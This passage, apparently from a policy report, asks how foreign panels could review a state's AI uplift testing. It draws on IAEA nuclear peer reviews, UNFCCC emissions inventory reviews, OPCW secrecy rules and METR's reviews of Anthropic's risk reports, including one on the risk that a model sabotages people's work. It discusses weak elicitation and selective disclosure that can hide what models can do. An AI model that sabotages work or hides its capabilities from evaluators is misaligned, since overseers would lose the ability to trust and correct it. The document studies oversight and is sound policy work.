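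### How often do countries act on the findings?

The general figures look much better than Japan's record. Plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on more than 95% of OSART issues by the follow-up visit, according to an IAEA analysis covered in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. But "satisfactory progress" could mean anything from a nearly finished repair to a sensible plan, so the share of issues that plants had resolved may be much lower.

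IRRS follow-up missions report how many of the earlier recommendations have been closed. In January 2024, seven experts and three IAEA staff returned to Britain for seven days, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. More than four years after the first mission, the team judged 19 of the 24 recommendations (79%) closed. The 19 included all seven that concerned Britain's main nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). The five still open were therefore the responsibility of other parts of government.

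Belgium was slower. By March 2026, about three years after its mission, it had fully implemented 8 of 17 recommendations (47%) but 14 of 15 suggestions, according to Devdiscourse's *IAEA Review Finds Belgium Strengthening Nuclear Safety Framework Amid Policy Shift*. Suggestions are probably easier to close, because a regulator only has to consider them. Readers of the trade press might not have realized that more than half of the recommendations were not fully implemented, because Dalton's (2026) *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* led with the reviewers' compliments.

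These percentages probably make the system look better than it is. Britain and Belgium both asked for their follow-ups, and a country that had ignored its reviewers would have less reason to ask. Japan's 2007 recommendations would not appear in any such count. A closure rate also shows only whether a country did what the reviewers advised, so it could reach 100% even if the reviewers had missed the worst problem. The IAEA's examples of indicators for judging IRRS missions include the government's engagement, the team's objectivity and professionalism, and the quality of the report, but not what the team missed.

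### What would carry over to AI

None of the main regulatory weaknesses in Japan was secret. The law put NISA inside the economy ministry and fixed the inspectors' timetable, and official guidance left precautions against severe accidents to the power companies. A panel that only read documents could have found all of this, while a team that spent six days in Japan still misjudged part of it. This is encouraging for document-only review, at least of institutions. A panel could learn from A's laws and agreements whether A's institute can demand a model or must ask for it, and whether a minister or a developer can block an unwelcome result.

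Visits matter more when written records are false. Japanese power companies repeatedly falsified safety records, including the results of leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the IAEA, employees' allegations exposed the practice in 2002, and its full extent took several more years to emerge. The 2007 reviewers discussed past cover-ups and noted an assurance from NISA, the regulator, that it had seen no sign of new ones since it improved its inspections, but they had little chance to test that assurance in a week.

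A panel that made no visits would be in an even weaker position. It could question A's testers, but it could not watch them run a test or ask a colleague working nearby why they had abandoned an earlier attempt.

The bigger obstacle is the lack of shared standards. IAEA requirements in force in 2007 included that a regulator have the authority to enter a site at any time. Japan's inspectors lacked that authority, so the review team could say so bluntly. On independence, the IAEA required only that the regulator be "effectively independent", a phrase loose enough that reviewers applied it to an agency inside an energy ministry.

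AI testing mostly lacks even the vaguer kind of standard. If a panel objected that A's testers had used too small a computing budget, A could reply that governments have never agreed on a minimum. Governments might do best to start with requirements that a reader can check, such as that an institute must see the transcripts of any trial it cites, and wait to require "adequate elicitation" until testers know better what it means.

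Another weakness is that reviews happen by invitation, so a government with something to hide can decline to invite reviewers. The European Union has partly addressed this by requiring member states to complete a peer review of nuclear safety every ten years, and they prefer to use IRRS, according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA’s Integrated Regulatory Review Service*. For nuclear security, *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2019) examines how to make reviews based on the IPPAS model general and sustainable. A commitment to regular AI reviews would stop A from inviting reviewers only when it expected a good result, although A might still narrow the scope.

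However, ten years would be far too long for findings about particular models, which can go out of date within months. The powers of A's institute and its testing rules will probably change more slowly, so a panel that borrowed from IRRS would do better to review those on a fixed schedule than to send a mission after every new model.

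## What does the review of national greenhouse gas inventories show about checking a state's own figures?

Nuclear missions mostly examine institutions, but a panel reviewing state A's report would also have to judge numbers, such as the 10-point uplift in A's trial with novices. Foreign experts have been checking governments' greenhouse gas inventories for more than 20 years under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. In these inventories, each government estimates how much of each gas its country emits and how much its forests and soils absorb. Officials calculate most of these amounts instead of measuring them, so reviewers have to judge the calculations.

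### How a reviewer can catch an error in a coal figure

The basic method for estimating emissions is to multiply activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas that each unit of activity releases. If a country burns 1,000,000 tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of CO2, it should report 2.4 million tonnes.

Suppose the country's officials used a factor of 2.0 and reported 2.0 million tonnes. A reviewer can divide the reported emissions by the reported coal and compare the result, 2.0, with the country's earlier reports, other countries' factors and the default values published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Some coal contains less carbon, so the officials may be able to justify their factor with laboratory results. If they can't, the reviewer can find and correct the missing 0.4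 million tonnes from the documents alone.

Coal that the officials left out is harder to notice. If they forgot a power station that burned 200,000 tonnes, they would report 800,000 tonnes of coal and 1.92 million tonnes of CO2. Dividing the CO2 by the coal would still give 2.4, so reviewers could not detect the omission that way. For this reason, developed countries have to estimate CO2 from fuel twice, once from the country's total fuel supply and once by adding up what power stations, factories and other users burned. The forgotten power station would leave a gap of 0.48 million tonnes between the two estimates, unless its coal was also missing from the supply figures.

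Reviewers can do these checks quickly only because every country fills in the same tables. Developed countries submit the tables each April with a written report on their methods. The tables cover every year from 1990 (for most countries) to two years before the submission. According to the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, officials have to explain any gap with a code, such as "not estimated", "not occurring", "included elsewhere" or "confidential". Staff at the treaty's secretariat first run standard comparisons between countries and years, and pass anything odd to the expert reviewers.

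### Who reviews the figures, and what they can see

Governments, and sometimes international organisations, nominate experts to a roster. According to the UNFCCC's *Review Process*, new reviewers must take a course and pass exams, and the reviews need more than 150 experts a year. The secretariat picks each team, which usually has a generalist and specialists in energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. Reviewers cannot be nationals of the country under review or have been nominated or funded by it. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

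In a desk review, the experts work from home. In a centralised review they meet in one place, usually Bonn, and go through several countries' inventories in a week. In an in-country review, the team visits the officials who compiled the inventory and can follow the "paper trail" from the original data to the reported emissions. In-country teams also see references and documents that the other teams generally do not, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Review Process*, a training course for reviewers.

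An AI review panel that worked only from documents would most resemble a desk or centralised review. The climate system makes little use of desk reviews. Its rules for developed countries allow only experienced experts to do them, at most once every three years for any one country. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, report that desk reviewers often struggle to stay committed and to get information from governments. So a panel of a dozen busy scientists would probably do better to meet for a week, with A's officials on call, than to read the files at home.

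Reviewing the inventories takes a lot of time. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, surveyed reviewers and secretariat staff and estimated that an in-country review takes about 150 working days and a centralised review about 83. With around 40 countries to review, that came to about 4,000 working days a year. Only 46 of the about 200 people he asked replied, so these figures are rough.

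If a country does not provide the information reviewers need to judge whether it followed the reporting rules, the review guidelines for developed countries require the team to assume that it did not and to say so in a published report. An AI panel could adopt the same rule without any agreement on how to test models. If A did not say how much computing power its testers used, the panel would treat the elicitation as inadequate until A showed otherwise.

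### Correcting a figure under Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on developed countries' emissions and let them trade allowances, so a mistake in an inventory could be worth a lot of money. Reviewers could therefore make an "adjustment", which the UNFCCC (2000) described as substituting a revised technical estimate when accounting for a country's emissions. They could do this only if the country's data were incomplete or not prepared using the agreed methods, and only after the country had had a chance to fix the problem.

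Reviewers also made adjusted figures deliberately cautious by applying a "conservativeness factor" to their estimates. Suppose the coal-burning country refused to give up its factor of 2.0. The reviewers would calculate 2.4 million tonnes, apply a conservativeness factor of, say, 1.05, and count 2.52 million tonnes against the country's limit. That is 120,000 tonnes more than if the country had corrected the figure itself.

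Countries thus had a good reason to revise their figures during the review, so formal adjustments are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers found. By September 2008, review teams had completed 36 of the 39 initial reviews under the Kyoto Protocol, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2008). The published emissions already included countries' own revisions. Austria's table, for instance, shows no adjustment to its 79 million tonnes for the starting year, but it does not show whether the reviewers had persuaded Austria to change anything.

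Only two of the 36 reviews led to a formal question about compliance, and both questions were about institutions rather than a particular wrong emissions total. One concerned Canada's registry for allowances, and Kyoto's compliance committee dropped the matter. The other concerned Greece's arrangements for compiling its inventory. The committee found Greece in breach of the rules and suspended it from most of the trading system until it resolved the problem.

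The Paris Agreement's review is less strict but covers far more countries. All of them must report every two years on their emissions and their progress towards targets they set themselves, though the poorest countries and small islands have some flexibility. Reviewers can point out where a report breaks the rules and recommend improvements, but they cannot substitute their own figure. Countries then present their progress at a public session and take questions from other governments. Cogswell (2026) says in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* that this stage has received relatively little attention.

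Nearly two years after the first reports were due, about a quarter of countries had not submitted one. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate summit in November, records 140 first reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries in the public stage. Hanle and colleagues had warned in 2019 that if every country reported on time, the reviews would need about three times as many experts and nearly four times as many secretariat staff. Late reports probably reduced the extra workload somewhat. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, before reviewers have finished with the first.

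Completing 112 reviews in about two years is a considerable achievement for a system with no penalties. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. This is encouraging for an AI panel that could only make recommendations, although countries may have cooperated partly because little was at stake.

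### Did the reviews make the figures more accurate?

Pulles tested this by comparing successive estimates of the same year's emissions. Developed countries reported their 2008 emissions five times between 2010 and 2014, and reviewers commented between reports. If the reviews were removing a common bias, such as underreporting, the later estimates should have moved mostly in one direction.

Excluding land use, most changes to national totals were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many decreases as increases. The totals are uncertain by about 3 to 8%, so Pulles could not show that the later figures were more accurate. He proposed that reviewers skip any issue that would change a total by less than a third or half of its uncertainty range.

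The reviews may still have been useful. The comparison began with the 2010 submissions, after several years of annual reviews, so it could have missed larger corrections made earlier. It also couldn't separate changes reviewers had requested from changes countries made for other reasons. And a country that expects someone to divide its emissions by its coal use has less reason to try a factor of 2.0. Pulles accepted that the reviews deter cheating and had made inventories more transparent and complete. In 2019, he and Hanle's other co-authors wrote that they had seen reviews directly improve the quality of reporting, though they were experienced reviewers and so hardly neutral.

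Land use was much worse. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported in some submissions that their land emitted greenhouse gases in 2008, and in others that it absorbed them that year. Review teams repeatedly accepted these reversals. Pulles thought the likely cause was the IPCC's guidance, which was either underdeveloped or open to different readings. He also wondered whether reviewing land use made any technical sense.

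The Paris reviews have a similar weakness. Each country chooses and defines its own indicators of progress, and Hanle and colleagues expected reviewers to struggle to judge them consistently. Even a rule that lets developed countries leave out very small sources of emissions was still causing inconsistent reviews three years after it was introduced. According to the UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews*, 87 experts met in 2026 to agree on how to handle eight problems that had come up in the Paris reviews.

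### When the atmosphere disagrees

Inventory reviewers check whether a country followed the agreed methods. As Pulles stresses, they do not compare its reported emissions with independent measurements, so an inventory can pass review and still be badly wrong.

Methane from the American oil and gas industry is a good example, because the United States was submitting its inventory for annual review at the time. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) combined ground measurements at hundreds of sites into a national estimate, which they checked against aircraft measurements over areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. They estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the official inventory implied. The official method probably missed leaks from malfunctioning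 equipment.

The US inventory was missing about 5 million tonnes of methane. A reviewer who divided reported emissions by activity could have found exactly the expected emission factor, because that factor was itself too low. In CO2 equivalent, the gap was only about 2% of total US emissions, so reviewers who applied Pulles's proposal to the national total alone might have decided that a 60% error in one industry was too small to pursue.

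Atmospheric measurements contradicted reported global progress in cutting emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. China and India, which made most of the refrigerant, had programmes to destroy the gas. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley and colleagues (2020) calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,000 tonnes a year. They then used air measurements from a network of remote stations, and a model of how gases spread and break down, to estimate actual emissions. They found that the world emitted 15,900 tonnes in 2018, give or take 900, the highest annual total on record.

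Either the reported cuts had not fully happened or factories were making unreported refrigerant. Global measurements could not determine which explanation was right or identify the factories responsible. The annual inventory reviews did not cover China or India, so the discrepancy was not a failure of those reviews. But it shows how far official figures can be from actual emissions when nobody checks them against atmospheric measurements.

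That check depends on funding for the stations, aircraft and satellites. The draft COP31 text expresses concern about threats to long-term observation networks. A government that dislikes the measurements could cut the networks' funding as well as attack the scientists.

### What AI assessments have in common with inventories

Uplift has a simple formula, the success rate of people using the AI minus that of a comparison group, but governments have not agreed what to put into it. Each tester chooses the task, the participants and the tools that the comparison group may use, whereas a tonne of coal is the same amount everywhere. There is also no accepted way to combine uplift at different steps. A country can add emissions from coal to emissions from cars, but 10 percentage points of uplift in laboratory work and 3 in obtaining materials do not add up to a national risk of 13.

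AI assessments have no default values either. The carbon content of a type of coal is fairly stable, but a default uplift for AI models would be out of date within months. The nearest substitute is another tester's result for the same model on the same task. This comparison is possible for open-weight models but much harder for A's closed ones.

Reviewers of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks have nothing like the atmosphere to sample. If nobody has carried out an AI-assisted biological attack, the reason could be that the models give little help or that very few people have tried. The risk of cyberattacks is easier to check, because victims and security companies see real attacks and sometimes find signs that the attackers used AI. A wave of such attacks could contradict A's claim that its models give no uplift, but only after the damage, and investigators might not be able to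 tell which model was involved. A test by a second laboratory would help, but it would be less independent than an air sample, because both laboratories might use the same poor prompts.

An uplift assessment is more like an estimate of emissions from land use than one of emissions from coal. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and the procedure, but they should expect to disagree about the result, and they might accept very different results from one year to the next.

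### A common reporting table for uplift

A common table, similar to the standard format GovAI recommends for companies, would not solve this, but it would make many errors and omissions easier to see. Governments would first have to agree on a list of steps towards each kind of harm, worded broadly enough not to help an attacker. A would then fill in a row for every combination of model and step, including those it had not tested.

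Each row would need the details of who ran the test and whether officials saw the underlying records, plus the results themselves. For A's trial, the main entries might look like this, with invented details for the model, the tools and the earlier result:

| Entry | A's answer | What a reviewer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and step | Model M, March version; laboratory work by novices | Look for models or steps with no test |
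| Status | Tested | Ask about rows marked "not tested", "covered elsewhere" or "confidential" |
| Success without the model | 10 of 50 | Compare with similar novices in other countries |
| Success with the model | 15 of 50 | Compare with other tests of the same model |
| Uplift and 95% interval | 10 points (−7 to +27) | Recalculate from the counts |
| Elicitation | Chat window and search tool; $40 of computing per person | Compare with what other testers used |
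| Previous result | 2 points, January version | Ask whether the model or the test changed |

Comparing results across countries would be the closest equivalent to dividing emissions by coal use. Suppose 20% of country A's novices succeed without the model, but only 5% do in three other countries that use the same task. A's participants may be unusually skilled, or the search engine they used may include an AI summary. Either could hide uplift, and a reviewer could raise the question without seeing the model or the dangerous details of the task. This only works if several countries use the same task, and a shared task becomes less useful if it leaks into training data.

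A also needs to keep old results in the table when it changes its methods. Climate reviewers look closely at recalculated results, and an AI panel should too. If A retested the January version with better tools and got 9 points instead of 2, most of the apparent rise between January and March would come from better elicitation, and earlier reassurances based on the score of 2 would have been wrong.

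At Pulles's figure of 83 working days for a centralised review, ten national assessments a year would take 830 days, which is full-time work for only about four people. Delay is a bigger problem. Under the Paris timetable that Hanle and colleagues describe, a country and the secretariat agree on a date at least 14 weeks before the review week, and the final report can come four months after it. The whole process can therefore take more than seven months, and by then A's developers may have replaced the model. A secretariat could run the standard comparisons on a new table much sooner, since the climate secretariat has only three weeks from the submission date to prepare its draft status report.

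Cyber tests would be the easiest to start with. AISI's published results for Zero Energy, its simulated company network, already give the number of attempts and successes, the median cost of a run and the known setup error. That is enough to fill in most of a row, although the entry for success without the model would have to read "not tested".

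## What evidence could foreign reviewers be allowed to see?

A reporting table contains only what A's officials enter. To check an entry, reviewers need some of the material behind it, and any of that material could be useful to others if it leaked. A rival state would want to know which attacks A fears and how well A can stop them. Competing AI companies would want training methods and release plans, and someone building a weapon would want the model's correct answers.

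These dangers do not all arise from the same documents, so A does not have to choose between full access and none. It could offer reviewers several levels of access, each adding material to the levels below.

| Rung | What reviewers can newly check | What a leak could give away |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public summary | Whether the conclusion follows from the published figures | Almost nothing, since A has already published it |
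| 2. Full report with redactions | The threat model, the methods, and any models or steps A did not test | To a rival state, the attacks that worry A most; to competitors, hints from the position and length of the cuts |
| 3. Unredacted report | Whether the cuts hid anything that weakens the conclusion | To competitors, the abilities of unreleased models; to a rival state, gaps in A's defences; to a weapon-maker, the steps where a model helps most |
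| 4. Written answers and interviews with testers | Why testers made their choices, which tests they abandoned, and whether they agree with the conclusion | The same as rung 3, plus whatever a tester lets slip and the names of people a rival state could target |
| 5. Underlying records | The counts, the scoring, the dropouts and the effort put into elicitation | To a weapon-maker, transcripts in which the model gave real help; to competitors, the best prompts and tools |
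| 6. Hazardous test items | Whether the questions are realistic, hard enough and correctly marked | To a weapon-maker, the answers; to a rival state, what A's weapons experts know |

Public and private versions of a report can differ in small but important ways. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate but less informative than "roughly two times" would have been.

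On rung 4, reviewers can get information that nobody had planned to write down. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, it saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Interviews can also reveal disagreement. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of their speed-up came from AI. An official report that presents a single view can easily hide this.

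Reviewers who see the underlying records could overturn a result. In A's trial, 10 of 50 novices succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 with it. Suppose reviewers read the transcripts and find that markers failed four people in the group with the model for skipping a step that a real attacker could also skip, and failed nobody in the other group for that reason. Reviewers on rung 3 could not find this error because they don't see the transcripts. Correcting it raises the score with the model to 19 of 50, and measured uplift from 10 percentage points to 18. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about +1 to +35 points, so A can no longer report "no statistically significant uplift".

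### Selective disclosure and the most dangerous questions

Canada's AI safety institute supports openness about tests but would keep dangerous material from the public, an exception it calls "selective disclosure". It made this case within the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute favours openness because a clear account of a test's purpose and method builds trust and lets others compare results.

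This is a sensible rule for publication. It would make most of rung 2 public and withhold rung 6. But it does not settle what a dozen named reviewers may read under supervision, which is what A and B would mostly argue about.

Reviewers also do not need to see every question. Suppose A's test has 200 questions and 20 of them are badly flawed. If reviewers draw 20 questions at random, they have an 89% chance of seeing at least one flawed question, and the other 180 questions stay secret. The reviewers have to draw the sample themselves, because A would be tempted to pick its best questions. A clean sample would still leave room for doubt. Even if 26 of the 200 questions were flawed, the chance of drawing a clean sample would be just over 5%, the usual cutoff for ruling out a possibility.

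In the same network, France's testing body advises testers with limited resources to work out first which results would change the next decision. Reviewers could treat requests for access the same way, asking for the next level only when what they would see might change their verdict. If the published counts already show that A's trial was too small, reviewers can say so without reading the pathogen questions.

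### What METR saw at Anthropic

The closest recent example of a document-only review is METR's study, from August to October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The records were extensive, and METR's list of them, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes training metrics, the computing used for each kind of training, internal models' benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model.

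Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

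The public evidence only loosely supports the headline claim. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. The claim therefore depends heavily on the hidden evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty.

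In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in September that outside scientists must generally assume that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust them beyond that. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, partly because that is how they can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepted that redactions would prevent perfect transparency. About six weeks later, METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

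Still, it is encouraging that Anthropic's control over the evidence did not get it a flattering verdict. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, Anthropic had invited METR in, could decline individual requests, and could presumably choose someone else next time. A government that invites reviewers would have the same powers unless it had given them up in an agreement.

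Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will protect it.

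A foreign panel would depend on the same argument and might do no better. Companies will own some of A's most useful evidence, and they may have shown it to A's officials on condition that the officials not share it. If A wants an international review, it would be wise to get the companies' permission to share this evidence before testing starts.

### A secret that two governments vouched for

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, without elaborating, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American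 partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment.

The public saw no evidence, but it learned that a second government had put its reputation behind the warning. The NSA had also left it unclear whether the warning was connected to a theoretical attack on newer cryptography that Anthropic had published that same week, and Whitehouse said it was not.

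However, "valid" could mean that British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, or only that they found the American account convincing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the response is adequate. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography, while the NCSC kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority British systems until the end of 2030. The two positions may be compatible, since they concern different networks, but only someone who knows the weakness can judge whether 2030 is soon enough.

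A mathematical weakness is also about the easiest kind of secret to vouch for, because an expert with the full argument can check it line by line, and two honest experts should reach the same answer. The British confirmation shows that vouching for hidden evidence can work quickly. An uplift assessment would be a much harder test, because experts could easily disagree about whether 50 novices resemble real attackers.

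The US and UK governments are also close intelligence partners, so a government that distrusts the US has little reason to be reassured by the UK. It would give more weight to confirmation from cryptographers in a country outside that partnership, because they would have no alliance to protect.

### Working arrangements for secrets

A body whose members distrust one another can still handle confidential material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, sends inspectors into chemical plants full of trade secrets. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs to do its job. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a country gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. The OPCW classifies sensitive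 material as restricted, protected or highly protected. A separate commission handles disputes over breaches, and the director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity.

The OPCW has also published a finding without the dangerous details. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, it publicly confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but put the name and structure in a classified report available to member states. Those states included Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack. This was a much wider audience than the NSA allowed for its cryptographic secret.

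An AI panel could adopt the OPCW's classification levels, secrecy agreements and advance notice. Discipline would be harder to copy, because OPCW inspectors are employees who can lose their jobs, while part-time reviewers would return to a university or government ministry. In some countries, the government could order those reviewers to report everything.

The IAEA's IPPAS missions on nuclear security share information with far fewer people. A few foreign specialists promise confidentiality and give their report to the host, which decides whether anyone else may read it. Some hosts have released edited versions. This works because the host is usually the one that needs the advice. In the AI case, B needs the verdict, so a report that A could withhold would be nearly useless to B. A panel might copy the IPPAS rules for its notes and evidence, but A would have to agree in advance that the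 panel will publish its conclusion.

Any office that stores such evidence will attract attackers. In 2018 Dutch intelligence caught Russian officers next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but counts both incidents as near-misses.

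METR's precautions are a useful guide to protecting confidential information day to day. METR uses six confidentiality levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model wrote (METR, 2026). New staff practise deflecting awkward questions and learn that even confirming that they lack access to something can reveal a secret, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination.

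Supervised reading rooms reduce the need to store anything. Reviewers would hand in their phones, read A's records in a guarded room and leave their notes behind for checking. The room should have an offline computer, because reviewers who can read 100 transcripts but can't search or recount them will miss a lot. A's guards should watch the door but not the screen, or A's officials would learn which files worried the reviewers and could prepare their answers.

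A cleared subpanel, for example three members of a panel of 12, could use the room on behalf of the others. The other nine would read the redacted report and send the three their questions. If each reviewer with access had an independent 1% chance a year of leaking something, through carelessness, hacking or intent, the chance of at least one leak a year would be 3% with the subpanel and 11% with the full panel.

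If A will not accept any foreign reviewer on the top rungs, the two sides could agree on an intermediary, such as a third country's testing institute. It would read the material and answer fixed questions from the panel, such as "Could the model run code during the test?" or "Did testers stop any runs early?" Short factual answers reveal little and are hard for the intermediary to slant. But the panel has to think of the right questions, whereas someone reading the logs might notice a problem nobody thought to ask about.

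### Wide membership or deep access

All these arrangements involve the same trade-off. A would show the most evidence to reviewers from its allies, whose verdict B would find least convincing. Including reviewers from B and from A's rivals would give the verdict more weight, but A would then probably stop at rung 2 or 3. A broad panel with a small cleared subpanel is a compromise, and whether B accepts it will depend mostly on who picks the three people in the reading room.

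Deeper access is not always worth having fewer reviewers from fewer countries. Reviewers on rung 2 can find untested models, missing comparison groups and conclusions that go beyond the data. If A has published a thorough report, a dozen scientists from a dozen countries who have read only that report may be more useful to B than three allied experts who have read everything. Deeper access matters more when the dispute is about elicitation or scoring, because most of the relevant evidence is on rungs 4 and 5.

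Reviewers who cannot share what they saw can at least state publicly what A withheld and whether it affected their conclusion. METR's statements show how much these can differ. METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, most of the best evidence was missing. Readers can sensibly place less weight on that verdict than on the earlier ones, but only because METR had secured the right to tell them about the missing evidence.

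For A's report, an entry might read: "A withheld all 200 test questions from the full panel. Three cleared reviewers drew 20 at random, read them, and found no serious flaws. The panel's view that the test was hard enough depends on their reading." Each entry should also give A's reason for withholding the material, because protecting a company's lead is a much weaker reason than keeping a recipe from a weapon-maker. Every review should include such a statement, even when A withheld nothing, so that its presence doesn't reveal that something was withheld.

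METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and a panel would sometimes have the same trouble. The panel also cannot list a trial that A never mentioned. But it can publish the number of requests that A refused and give A no credit for evidence that no reviewer has read. If A claims that a secret second trial confirmed its result and nobody outside A's government may see it, the panel should judge A's report as if that trial had never happened.

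## Can reviewers who only read documents detect weak testing?

Reviewers who only read documents can detect a flaw only if the documents contain evidence of it. Anyone with a summary of A's trial can see that 50 people per group is too few. A reviewer needs the transcripts to find out that the markers were too strict. If A ran a second trial and never mentioned it, even the complete records of the first would not reveal it.

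| Flaw in A's testing | Can reviewers see it in a summary? | Can they see it in the underlying records? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | Yes, if A gives the group sizes | Yes |
| No comparison group, or an unsuitable one | Usually | Yes |
| Poor elicitation | Only if A lists the tools and budget | Mostly |
| Miscounts and bad scoring | Rarely | Yes |
| A route to harm that A never considered | Only by comparing the report with a list of their own | No better than in the summary |
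| A trial that A ran but did not report | No | No |
| A failure that A has not noticed | No | Sometimes, if someone searches the raw data |

Most of the evidence on how well reviewers do comes from reviews of AI companies' reports. The most detailed of these reviews concern the risk that AI will speed up AI research rather than weapons risk, but the work is much the same. In both cases, the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports someone else's argument that a model is safe.

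### What a careful reader can get from a summary

Sample size is the easiest thing to check, and officials can underestimate how much it matters. Suppose a trial has 20 novices in each group, and 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. The model triples a novice's chance of success, which any government would want to know. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 12 percentage points, so the true difference of 20 points is only 1.63 standard errors, below the 1.96 normally required for statistical significance.

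By this normal approximation, the trial would detect a tripling of the success rate only about 37% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, would detect it about 24% of the time. About 60 people per group would raise the chance of detection to 80%.

Reviewers can do this calculation without seeing any results. They need only the group sizes and a guess at how often novices succeed, although experts can get that guess badly wrong.

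Comparison groups are also fairly easy to judge if the researchers describe them honestly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers novices who attempted biology tasks on a computer, with or without AI. For one difficult virology task, the researchers gave the novices the published paper that documents the key method. They acknowledge that this made the task closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature, and probably reduced the measured uplift. They also could not rule out that some participants had used AI models elsewhere. A reader who knows this can treat the result as a likely underestimate, but the test would have looked fair if the researchers had not mentioned the paper.

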